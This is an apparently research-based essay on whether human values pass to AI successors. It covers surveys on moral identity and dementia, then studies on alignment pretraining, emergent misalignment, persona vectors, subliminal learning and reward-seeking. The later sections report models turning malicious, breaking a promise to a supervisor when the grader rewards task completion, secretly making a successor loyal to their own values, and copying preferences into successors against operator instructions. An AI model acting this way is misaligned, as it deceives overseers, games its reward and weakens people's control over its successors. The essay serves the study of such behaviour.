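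The best evidence against the rival reading, that patients lose only self-control, comes from *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*. Researchers showed scenes of accidental and deliberate harm to 37 patients in the early or mild stages of the disease and 30 healthy people. The patients did worse on several aspects of empathy, and poor control or trouble recognising emotions and thoughts could account for most of the differences, but not for their weaker concern for the victim. Feeling sorry for someone doesn't require holding back an impulse, so patients who had lost only self-control should have felt as sorry for the victim as healthy people did.

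The question is more open for vmPFC patients. Their missing skin reactions suggest that the prospect of harming someone no longer moves them. But in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse so that both get nothing, vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results, and adds that the moral dilemmas were hypothetical whereas the money was real. These patients may still care about how others treat them, but less about how they treat others. Or they may be quick to anger and unable to restrain it, which would favour the rival reading.

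Better tests would remove the need for self-control. Researchers could ask a patient to decide calmly now whether part of next month's money should go to his wife, with no way to change the decision later. If he has lost only self-control, he should choose much as he did before he became ill, and he might welcome a rule that limited his spending. If he no longer cares about her, he won't be generous even without temptation.

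Apathy would confuse the result, since an apathetic patient might do little for anyone. So researchers should also measure how hard patients will work to earn a reward for themselves and the same reward for someone else. A patient who works as hard as ever for himself but no longer does so for his wife has probably lost some of his concern for her, whereas one who makes little effort for either may only have lost motivation.

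These tests would be most informative if researchers could give them before the damage happened. Some families carry a genetic form of frontotemporal dementia, so carriers could take the tests years before any symptoms and again as the illness developed. The rival reading would be wrong for those patients if their concern for others fell while their self-control was still normal, and probably right if their self-control failed first and the choices they made when calm stayed the same.

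## Surveys of what people think makes someone the same person

In surveys, people usually say that moral character matters more than memory to whether someone is still the same person, whereas Locke and many later philosophers put memory first. Psychologists have asked the public about imagined changes to a person, and the relatives of people with dementia about real ones.

### Losing a conscience, a past or a taste for rock music

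Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car crash. In one version, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the other four, he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his memory of everything before the accident, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

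The average rating was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. The neutral point was 4, so people leaned slightly towards saying that Jim without his memories was still Jim, and slightly against saying so of Jim without his conscience. The difference between these two ratings was 0.58 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect.

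Three of the other studies compared whole categories of traits:

| Imagined change | People | Scale | Moral traits | Memories | Desires and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pill removes one trait | 209 | 0–100% changed | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| A soul moves to a new body | 318 | 1–7, trait goes with the soul | 4.73 | 4.21 | 4.14 |
| A friend has aged 40 years | 79 | 0–100% change to true self | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 |

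In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose every moral trait more often than any non-moral trait. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings, intelligence in 38% and messiness in 6%.

Ratings varied widely between types of memory. Participants thought that losing traumatic memories would change a person by 65.5%, compared with 64.3% for losing empathy. The figure was 53.4% for losing cherished memories of time with parents, but only 21.7% for losing memories of commuting to work. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to the extent that they bear on a person's relationships.

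People also cared less about distinctiveness than Parfit's rule for weighing psychological connections would suggest. Empathy, which nearly everyone has, counted for far more than a taste for rock music. In the ageing study, when participants thought a change was rarer, they thought it affected the true self less. This helps anyone who hopes that humanity's widely shared values will last, because people seem to consider those values the most essential.

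But the studies support a claim about *moral* values, which are only some of the things people care about for their own sake. Participants judged that losing every desire did no more damage to Jim's identity than losing every memory. The story about his conscience also combines two losses, since he can no longer judge right from wrong and is no longer moved by the suffering of others. An AI might well be able to judge right from wrong without being moved by suffering, and we can't tell from these ratings how much people would mind.

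### What relatives of dementia patients said

Jim is imaginary, and people may misjudge how they would react to a real person in his condition. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 people, recruited through online support groups, who had a relative or friend with a neurodegenerative disease. About three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour; Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

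| Average answer | ALS (58) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep the changes are (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so the differences in the first three rows don't simply reflect how disabled the patients were. When Strohminger and Nichols combined the identity questions into one score, patients with frontotemporal dementia scored 0.45 standard deviations worse than those with Alzheimer's and 1.54 worse than those with ALS.

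The respondents also rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 30 traits, 15 moral (such as honesty and compassion) and 15 non-moral (such as curiosity and humour). Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how well each kind of change predicted the identity score with the others held constant. They reported the results as standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.5 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the symptom goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in perceived identity change.

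Moral change predicted identity change with a coefficient of 0.73. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), while memory loss (−0.03) and change in the non-moral traits had essentially none. Among the frontotemporal patients alone, a score based on symptoms such as reduced empathy and antisocial behaviour predicted identity change even more strongly (0.80).

The result for memory is less certain than that suggests. The main analysis used a single measure for memory loss but combined 15 ratings for moral change, and a single rating is usually noisier, which tends to make its effect look smaller. When Strohminger and Nichols looked only at the Alzheimer's patients and combined five memory ratings, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but with 114 patients, that is weak evidence that memory is irrelevant. The coefficient for moral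 change was still nearly twice as large, at 0.52 in the table of results (the text gives 0.56).

The same people rated both the symptoms and the identity change, and they did so only once. A wife who already felt that her husband was a stranger might judge his honesty and kindness more harshly as a result. Ratings of the patient's character by someone outside the family, taken before and after the illness began, would help rule this out.

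### When the change is for the better

Some successionists say AI would be morally better than humanity. If people think moral change disrupts identity, it therefore matters whether they include changes for the better.

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people one of two stories about Gage. In one, an extremely kind man who enjoys helping people becomes extremely cruel after the accident. In the other, a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then read that Art thinks one person has changed, while Bart thinks the original Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is somebody else. They rated whom they agreed with on a seven-point scale, from Art at the low end to Bart at the high end. On average, both groups sided more with Art, but people who read that Phineas became cruel did so less firmly (3.26) than people who read that he became kind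 (2.61), a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

Tobia also reversed Parfit's story of the young Russian. In the new version, the young man opposes giving his land to the peasants, makes his wife promise to hold him to that, and later changes his mind. Another 140 people read one version or the other. Those who read the reversed story were more inclined to say that the old man was the same person and could release his wife from her promise (2.85 against 3.63 on the same scale).

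The young man is equally attached to his ideals in both versions, yet participants gave this less weight when the new ideals were, presumably, ones they preferred. So their answers partly reflected their own values rather than his. Tobia points out that if the direction of change is irrelevant to identity, this result is a reason to distrust such intuitions as evidence about identity. If direction does matter, then whether someone remains the same person depends partly on whether he changed for the better.

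People might therefore see a successor that seemed kinder than humans as a truer continuation of humanity than an equally different one that seemed crueller. This would be a fact about how people judge, and the successor's kindness might not have come from humans. People would also have to agree that the successor was better, so someone who admires an AI for its intelligence or its power to grow can't expect the same reaction from people who don't see those as moral improvements.

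Tobia's participants were outsiders judging the Russian's values, whereas people alive today would be judging what happens to their own values in an AI succession. Their approval therefore bears on whether they could accept the change. But they would need to know what the new values were and why the successor held them, and they could not learn either from being told only that it was "better".

People also see moral improvement as changing who someone is. In the pill study, participants judged that removing psychopathy changed a person by 73.6%, the highest score among the moral traits and higher than the score for removing empathy. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a research summary, reports that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. Tobia's studies had no version in which Phineas stayed the same, so the low score for the kinder Phineas shows only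 that people found improvement less disruptive than decline. These results suggest that a successor much better than us would seem less like us than one that had only forgotten our history.

### Whether people mean "same person" literally

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that participants in many of these experiments may be judging similarity, how much someone resembles his earlier self, when the researchers take them to be judging numerical identity, whether he is one and the same individual. In everyday speech, a woman who says that her friend came back from a year abroad a different person doesn't think that someone else came back in the friend's place.

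De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that similarity can't explain why the direction of a moral change matters. A kind man who becomes cruel changes as much as a cruel man who becomes equally kind, yet people more often say that the improved man is still himself. They explain this by a widespread belief that everyone has a good "true self", which improvement brings out and decline destroys. They also cite mediation analyses, which test whether one judgement accounts for another, and report that beliefs about a good essence explained the identity judgements while ratings of similarity did not.

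They add that Gage's family, in calling him "no longer Gage", meant more than that he had stopped being nice. This is weak support, because there are few reliable records of Gage's character.

In their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people think of goodness as the most important thing about a person, but argue that a person can lose it without ceasing to exist. They imagine surgeons putting Fred's brain into the body of Bob, who has died. Everyone would give the patient a new name and legal identity, but nobody does that for a man who has turned bad.

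Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested the objection by repeating both designs with some plainer questions. They found Tobia's effect again among the 268 people in the final analysis, at 3.32 for decline and 2.65 for improvement. When asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors, 92.0% of those who read that Phineas became cruel said one, as did 93.1% of those who read that he became kind. Participants in both groups also agreed that the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn, where Phineas grew up.

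The results were similar for Jim, with 171 participants. They agreed least that he was "still Jim" when he had no conscience (3.22, where higher scores mean less agreement), more when he had no memories (2.73) and most when he was unchanged (1.93). The difference between the no-conscience and no-memory scores was 0.29 standard deviations, half the original size, and was not statistically significant. In each group, between 86% and 93% of participants counted one person, with the highest share in the group whose Jim had no conscience.

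De Freitas and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say a changed person keeps his body and birth date, so people must admit he is still there in a superficial sense. That could explain the answers about Brooklyn, and someone asked to count people may simply count bodies. But if every plain question about identity measures only the superficial sense, it is hard to see what would count against their view. Starmans and Bloom seem right that most people don't think a man who becomes cruel has literally been replaced.

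In everyday speech, people can talk about the same person as both lost and still here. Urminsky and Bartels describe someone who says of a relative with dementia, "I lost my grandmother a long time ago", and also, "I visited my grandmother today", without feeling any contradiction.

For the survival of human values, numerical identity is less important than whether the later being cares about what the earlier one cared about. The Phineas who enjoys harming people is still Phineas, but he has lost his kindness, and knowing that he is the same man would not comfort his friends. A daughter, by contrast, can share her father's values without being him. Starmans and Bloom's objection therefore undermines the surveys as evidence about identity, but the surveys are still useful as evidence about which losses people mind.

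However, people may be responding to a loss of purpose rather than a loss of morality. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies that varied a person's moral character separately from his purpose. One example was Stanley, a skilled hacker of bad character. They found that losing purpose directly affected identity judgements, while losing moral character did not. If they are right, researchers surveying people about humanity would first have to find out what people think humanity is for, which may be harder than asking them whether cruelty is wrong.

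### Other cultures, and things that aren't people

All of Strohminger and Nichols's participants in 2014 were American. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* discusses experiments on the belief that the true self is good, run in the United States, Colombia, Russia and Singapore. In all four countries, people were readier to say that a change reflected someone's true self when the change was for the better. The contributor objects that related evidence, on whether cultures see moral features as central to the self, bears only indirectly on whether everyone distinguishes a true self from the rest of the self. The four-country experiments didn't compare morality with memory, so they don't show whether people outside the United States would rank the two in the same order as the Americans did.

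A belief about the self may also have little effect on what someone fears. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Hindus, Westerners and three Buddhist groups. Tibetan monastics denied most strongly that the self continues over time, and the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monastics feared death more than any other group did and were less generous. Persuading people that humanity does or doesn't continue in AI might similarly do little to change how they feel about being replaced.

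There is less evidence about groups. In the same journal club, one of the true-self researchers replied that people also see a good essence in nonhuman entities, and researchers have asked about nations, among other things. If people think of humanity this way, they might regard war and cruelty as never really part of it, and accept a successor that had only humanity's virtues as its true heir.

The study of souls describes the scenario most like uploading, because participants imagined Jim's soul in a body with none of his original traits. They were more confident that his honesty or wickedness would go with him than that his memories would, and their answers hardly depended on whether they believed in souls. But a soul is supposed to carry a person's essence, while a brain scan would copy whatever was in the brain, so the study shows what people regard as essential rather than what they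 expect of an upload.

### What a survey about AI would have to ask

None of these studies covered AI or what a successor to humanity would have to inherit. A poll on whether AI should replace humanity wouldn't show that either, since many people would say no simply because they don't want to die or lose their children.

Jim's case and the dementia study both concern other people, but someone who hopes that humanity will live on through AI is thinking about "us". Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing all one's memories might feel worse to the person who loses them than to his friends, who can still enjoy his company. Memory might therefore count for more here than it did with Jim. In their later paper, they mention some evidence that moral values are also central to people's judgements about themselves, though perhaps less so.

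A better survey could describe four successors: one that knows all of human history and cares about the things humans care about, one with only the knowledge, one with only the concern, and one with neither. A successor with the concern would be moved by suffering, love its companions and keep its promises. To deal with Starmans and Bloom's objection, researchers should ask separately whether humanity still exists, how much the successor resembles it, and whether anything the participant cares about has survived. They should also vary whether the successor's values came from humans or only happen to match, because the earlier studies don't show whether people would mind the difference.

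The answers would be direct evidence of whether the argument from memory consoles people. If most people felt no comfort at the thought of a successor that remembered everything and cared about nothing, telling them that AI has read all their books would not console them. But a survey can accurately record what most people want to preserve even when they are wrong about what is worth preserving. In many past societies, most people would have wanted a successor to continue slavery and the worship of their gods.

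## Experiments on whether AI models inherit values along with human knowledge

Researchers can make small-scale versions of an AI successor that knows all of human history without caring about any of it, though nobody has built a full one. They copy a language model, train the copies on different data, and test each copy's knowledge and conduct before and after that training. Such before-and-after tests are seldom possible with brain-injured patients.

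### What a model takes from human text

Developers train a language model roughly like this:

1. They gather a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. A program checks which token really came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have been slightly more probable.
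4. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Some developers add a shorter stage called midtraining, with better text.
5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns in the same way from requests paired with suitable answers.
6. In preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, the program makes an answer more probable if people or an automated grader scored it higher.

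The first four steps are pretraining and the last two are post-training.

In step 3, the program penalises the model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. If a wedding memoir continues with "church" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave 0.05, the penalty is 3.0. Over a whole library, the model can lower its penalties only by learning facts, styles and a good deal of what writers care about.

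Pretraining rewards a model for knowing what people value, but it doesn't directly reward holding those values. The penalty for a wrong prediction is the same whether or not the model shares the writer's concerns. Suppose the training data includes an abolitionist's pamphlets and a slave trader's letters. To predict both equally well, the model has to represent what motivated each man, and sharing one man's motives would only get in the way of predicting the other.

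A defender of the argument from memory can reasonably reply that when a developer asks a language model to continue a text as an AI assistant, the assistant is the one character whose predicted actions become the model's own. So it matters how the training text leads the model to predict an AI will act.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal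 to the AI's own values.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random between two options would give the misaligned action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than chance. The human record alone had given it hardly any tendency to behave well. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs made a large difference and lowered the average score on seven standard tests by at most four percentage points. The difference persisted after both models went through identical post-training. When both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model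 trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and larger ones might draw more on the rest of their training data. Still, these models had nearly the same knowledge of humanity and behaved very differently.

### Where a model's opinions come from

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. Averaging these estimates gives three probabilities per topic, and drift is the change in each over a training stage.

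Most of the drift came early in supervised fine-tuning and depended on the dataset. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions, but 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

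Preference optimisation then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express much the same views. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts with opposing answers, some training methods did shift the models' opinions. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall during fine-tuning.

Two people who care equally about fairness can disagree about immigration, so an opinion on it isn't quite a value. A model may also give a neutral answer only because it has learned to be polite. The study is better evidence of how easily post-training changes the opinions a model expresses than of the values behind them.

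*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examines something closer to a value, the compassion for animals that models acquired during midtraining. Later training in helpfulness eroded this compassion, though nobody was trying to remove it, while later training in coding left it intact.

Researchers can also change a model's values deliberately without much loss of knowledge. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports attempts to strengthen ten basic values in three models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, fine-tuning lowered the models' scores by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Adjusting selected neurons, the small units of the network, changed the scores by −1.6 to +0.2 points.

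### Models that turned malicious and kept their knowledge

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The result for educational code suggests that the model turned malicious because of the bad faith of passing flawed code off as ordinary help, not because of the flaws themselves.

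Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, but not in models trained on good advice in those fields. Their fairly strict definition of misalignment covered malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

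The share of harmful answers varies a lot between studies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% for a model trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for risky financial advice and 27.3% for dangerous sports advice, each from 1,344 answers to unrelated prompts. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where the training data also included ordinary chat, only one of six models was significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%.

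These results would be weak evidence about values if the training had just damaged the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with lost ability, so it matters whether anyone measured the models' general knowledge before and after training. The paper adds that the measured rates of misalignment depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds.

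In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers written in an "evil" character. The models became malicious across many subjects, but their scores on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed. Training on merely incorrect advice lowered the scores in every subject area but produced almost no malice. This second result conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because the models were smaller. Within this study, though, lost knowledge can't explain the malice.

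In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and varied how wrong the answers were. With the mathematics data, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. MMLU scores stayed about the same, apart from a very modest drop with some of the trivia data.

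The researchers also looked at what the model still knew about the subjects it was answering wrongly. In its own words it gave wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answer more probability. They then trained copies of the model to assert one false fact each, about 12 recent events and topics. To estimate how much a copy still believed the truth, they used a probe, a simple formula that reads a score for "true" from the model's internal activity:

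surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated statements

The more a copy still believed the truth, the more misaligned it was (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, where 1 is a perfect linear correlation). When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false claim was true, the copies tended to believe the claim, and 11 of the 12 were less misaligned.

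This result counts against the idea that values survive wherever knowledge does, because the copies that kept more of the truth behaved worse. It is only a correlation across 12 facts, one of which (about Pluto) didn't fit the pattern. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the model asserting things it doesn't believe. If so, knowledge doesn't generally harm values, though it doesn't protect them either.

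### The villains in the library

Two methods of looking inside models help explain why such narrow training has such broad effects. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Starting from a plain description of a trait, such as dishonesty, researchers get a model to produce some answers that show the trait and some that don't. At a chosen layer, the model's activity while answering is a long list of numbers. The persona vector **v** is the difference between the two averages:

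**v** = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Researchers can then change the activity from **h** to **h** + α**v** while the model is writing, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. They can also measure how far training moves a model along **v**. In the experiments with wrong answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the largest shifts towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

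When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the vectors to screen the training data, they could detect that a dataset was false but couldn't predict which of two equally false datasets would misalign the model more.

Wang and colleagues used another method, which breaks a model's activity into about 2.1 million features. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment, and the most effective was one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers mentioned in their written reasoning that they were taking on a "bad boy" persona.

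Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features by searching a million web documents for the text that activated them most. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful schemes. The malicious models had in a sense inherited something human, because they learned about both villains and heroes from human writing.

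This partly supports the argument from memory. Models do seem to absorb whole characters from human text, including their motives, and not only facts. But that text doesn't determine which character a model will act as, and training on a few thousand bad answers, or far fewer good ones, can change it. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

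### A model that learned what its grader wanted

In those experiments, researchers chose data to make models worse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead studied what happens when a company mainly wants a model to be capable. The study used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work. The run included no safety training.

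A model that cares about honesty and a model that cares about its score behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers made two versions of each saved copy. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both versions a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

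| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy's honesty depended on who it thought was grading it. An ordinary honesty test could easily miss this, because the later copy looks like the more honest of the two in the column where the grader rewards honesty. The copy also had the relevant knowledge of what people wanted, since the documents described the leadership's wishes as well as the grader's, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning.

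The later copy also sided with the grader more often on coding style, where users or developers wanted something else. The trend was upward on average, but its strength varied between tasks. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues found that training another OpenAI model to cheat for reward raised the average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

None of these copies is the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. The researchers also can't tell whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But they do show that further training can make a model more capable while making its good conduct depend more on reward. The same pattern appears in students who learn whatever the examiner likes, and people don't usually hope to pass it on.

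### A love of owls in a list of numbers

Emergent misalignment leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes its conduct. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, looks like the reverse, because a preference passes from one model to another without any information about it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

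1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, for instance cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on what is left.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a particular preference often names that preference as its own. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, shows the effect of the number training by itself.

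The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, and the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training, the share was only 12.9%. In their experiments, the effect appeared only when they trained a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA), not when they trained all the weights.

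Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on that last point in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights. They also tested how far the effect depends on a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models that began with different random weights. They explained this by proposing that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output makes it more like the other in every respect, including ones that don't appear in the output.

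Tang and colleagues trained many student models with different settings and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. Pythia and OLMo are families of openly available models.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
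| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is far stronger with one.

The student already knew what owls and cats were, and training on the numbers only shifted its preference, so this result doesn't show that values can be transferred without memory. The same kind of training can also transfer skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on its answers rose to 59.8% accuracy on letter counting, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A student from a different model family gained almost nothing. This training seems to make a student more like a nearly identical teacher in general, in skills as well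 as values.

Models can pick up traits that their training text doesn't express, and this works well when one copy of a model learns from another. But a human brain shares no starting weights with a language model and differs from it far more than a Pythia model differs from an OLMo model. Any human values a model learns from text therefore presumably come from what the text says, which matters for anyone who hopes that the sheer volume of human writing will pass those values on unnoticed.

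### From one generation of models to the next

Models increasingly learn from other models, so a value that reaches one generation still has to reach the next. Some values already pass openly between models. The WildChat data made Bhatia's models neutral on immigration. It came from conversations with an earlier model known for cautious answers, and the newer models picked up that caution.

Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also inherit values. Developers usually make them by adapting an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model underneath. The clearest difference was in how they weighed agency, roughly achievement and independence, against communion, or connection with others. This difference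 remained across different sources and amounts of preference data. A developer who picks a base model for its performance may therefore also be picking values for later models.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a preference for owls down a line of models. The first model learned it from text about owls. Each of the next ten was a fresh copy of the same base model and learned only from numbers that the previous model had produced. As the title indicates, the preference decayed slowly and its expression was silenced. This is the closest laboratory version so far of a chain of successors, though a liking for owls is a very simple trait, and real developers don't start each generation from an identical copy.

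The strength of a model's preference is also a poor predictor of how well the model will pass it on. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give teacher models a love of bears. Writing the statements of preference in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference, but their students acquired less of it.

A model that helps build its successor might also choose what to pass on. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that a model could regard its successor as another self, which would give it a reason to reproduce its own preferences in the successor and ignore the operator's instructions. This would help carry on human values only if the first model in the line had them.

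### Whose values the models express

Since people disagree about values, a model that inherits human values must inherit some people's more than others'. Researchers usually test for this by giving models questions from international surveys, but these tests can measure two different things.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested what models know about people's values. They asked four recent models to predict how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. They then placed the predictions on a map with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression and tolerance. The models' placements were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units away from the countries' latest surveyed positions. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre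 of the map.

The models were worse at tracking how values change. Their picture of a country's values was on average 4.5 to 7 years out of date, depending on the model. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured only 45% to 68% of the typical shift. A successor with the same flaw would represent humanity's values as more fixed than they were.

The models placed Iran more accurately than any other country. Nobody would conclude from this that they share Iranians' religious convictions, so this kind of accuracy shows only knowledge of values.

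Researchers test a model's default values by leaving the country out of the prompt. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models this way and found that the values of most of them were closest to those of the United States, even though two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports a default preference for self-direction and for universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

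These leanings depend partly on how researchers ask. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that models can answer differently when they can write freely, and that small wording changes can alter their choices. It also cites a study in which GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American ones. But *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asks three models for practical advice instead of using questionnaires, and also finds that the values they express aren't culturally neutral.

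So if models like these do preserve human values, they seem most likely to preserve those of educated Westerners. Such a successor might share little of what a devout villager in Pakistan cares about, although it could describe her beliefs quite well.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined the values that the company's Claude models express in ordinary use. It analysed 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 that called for some judgement. The researchers counted any consideration that seemed to guide an answer as a value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also taken part in most of the conversations, did the labelling and identified 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude strongly resisted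 what the user wanted in 3.0% of conversations, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. In those cases, it tended to appeal to preventing harm.

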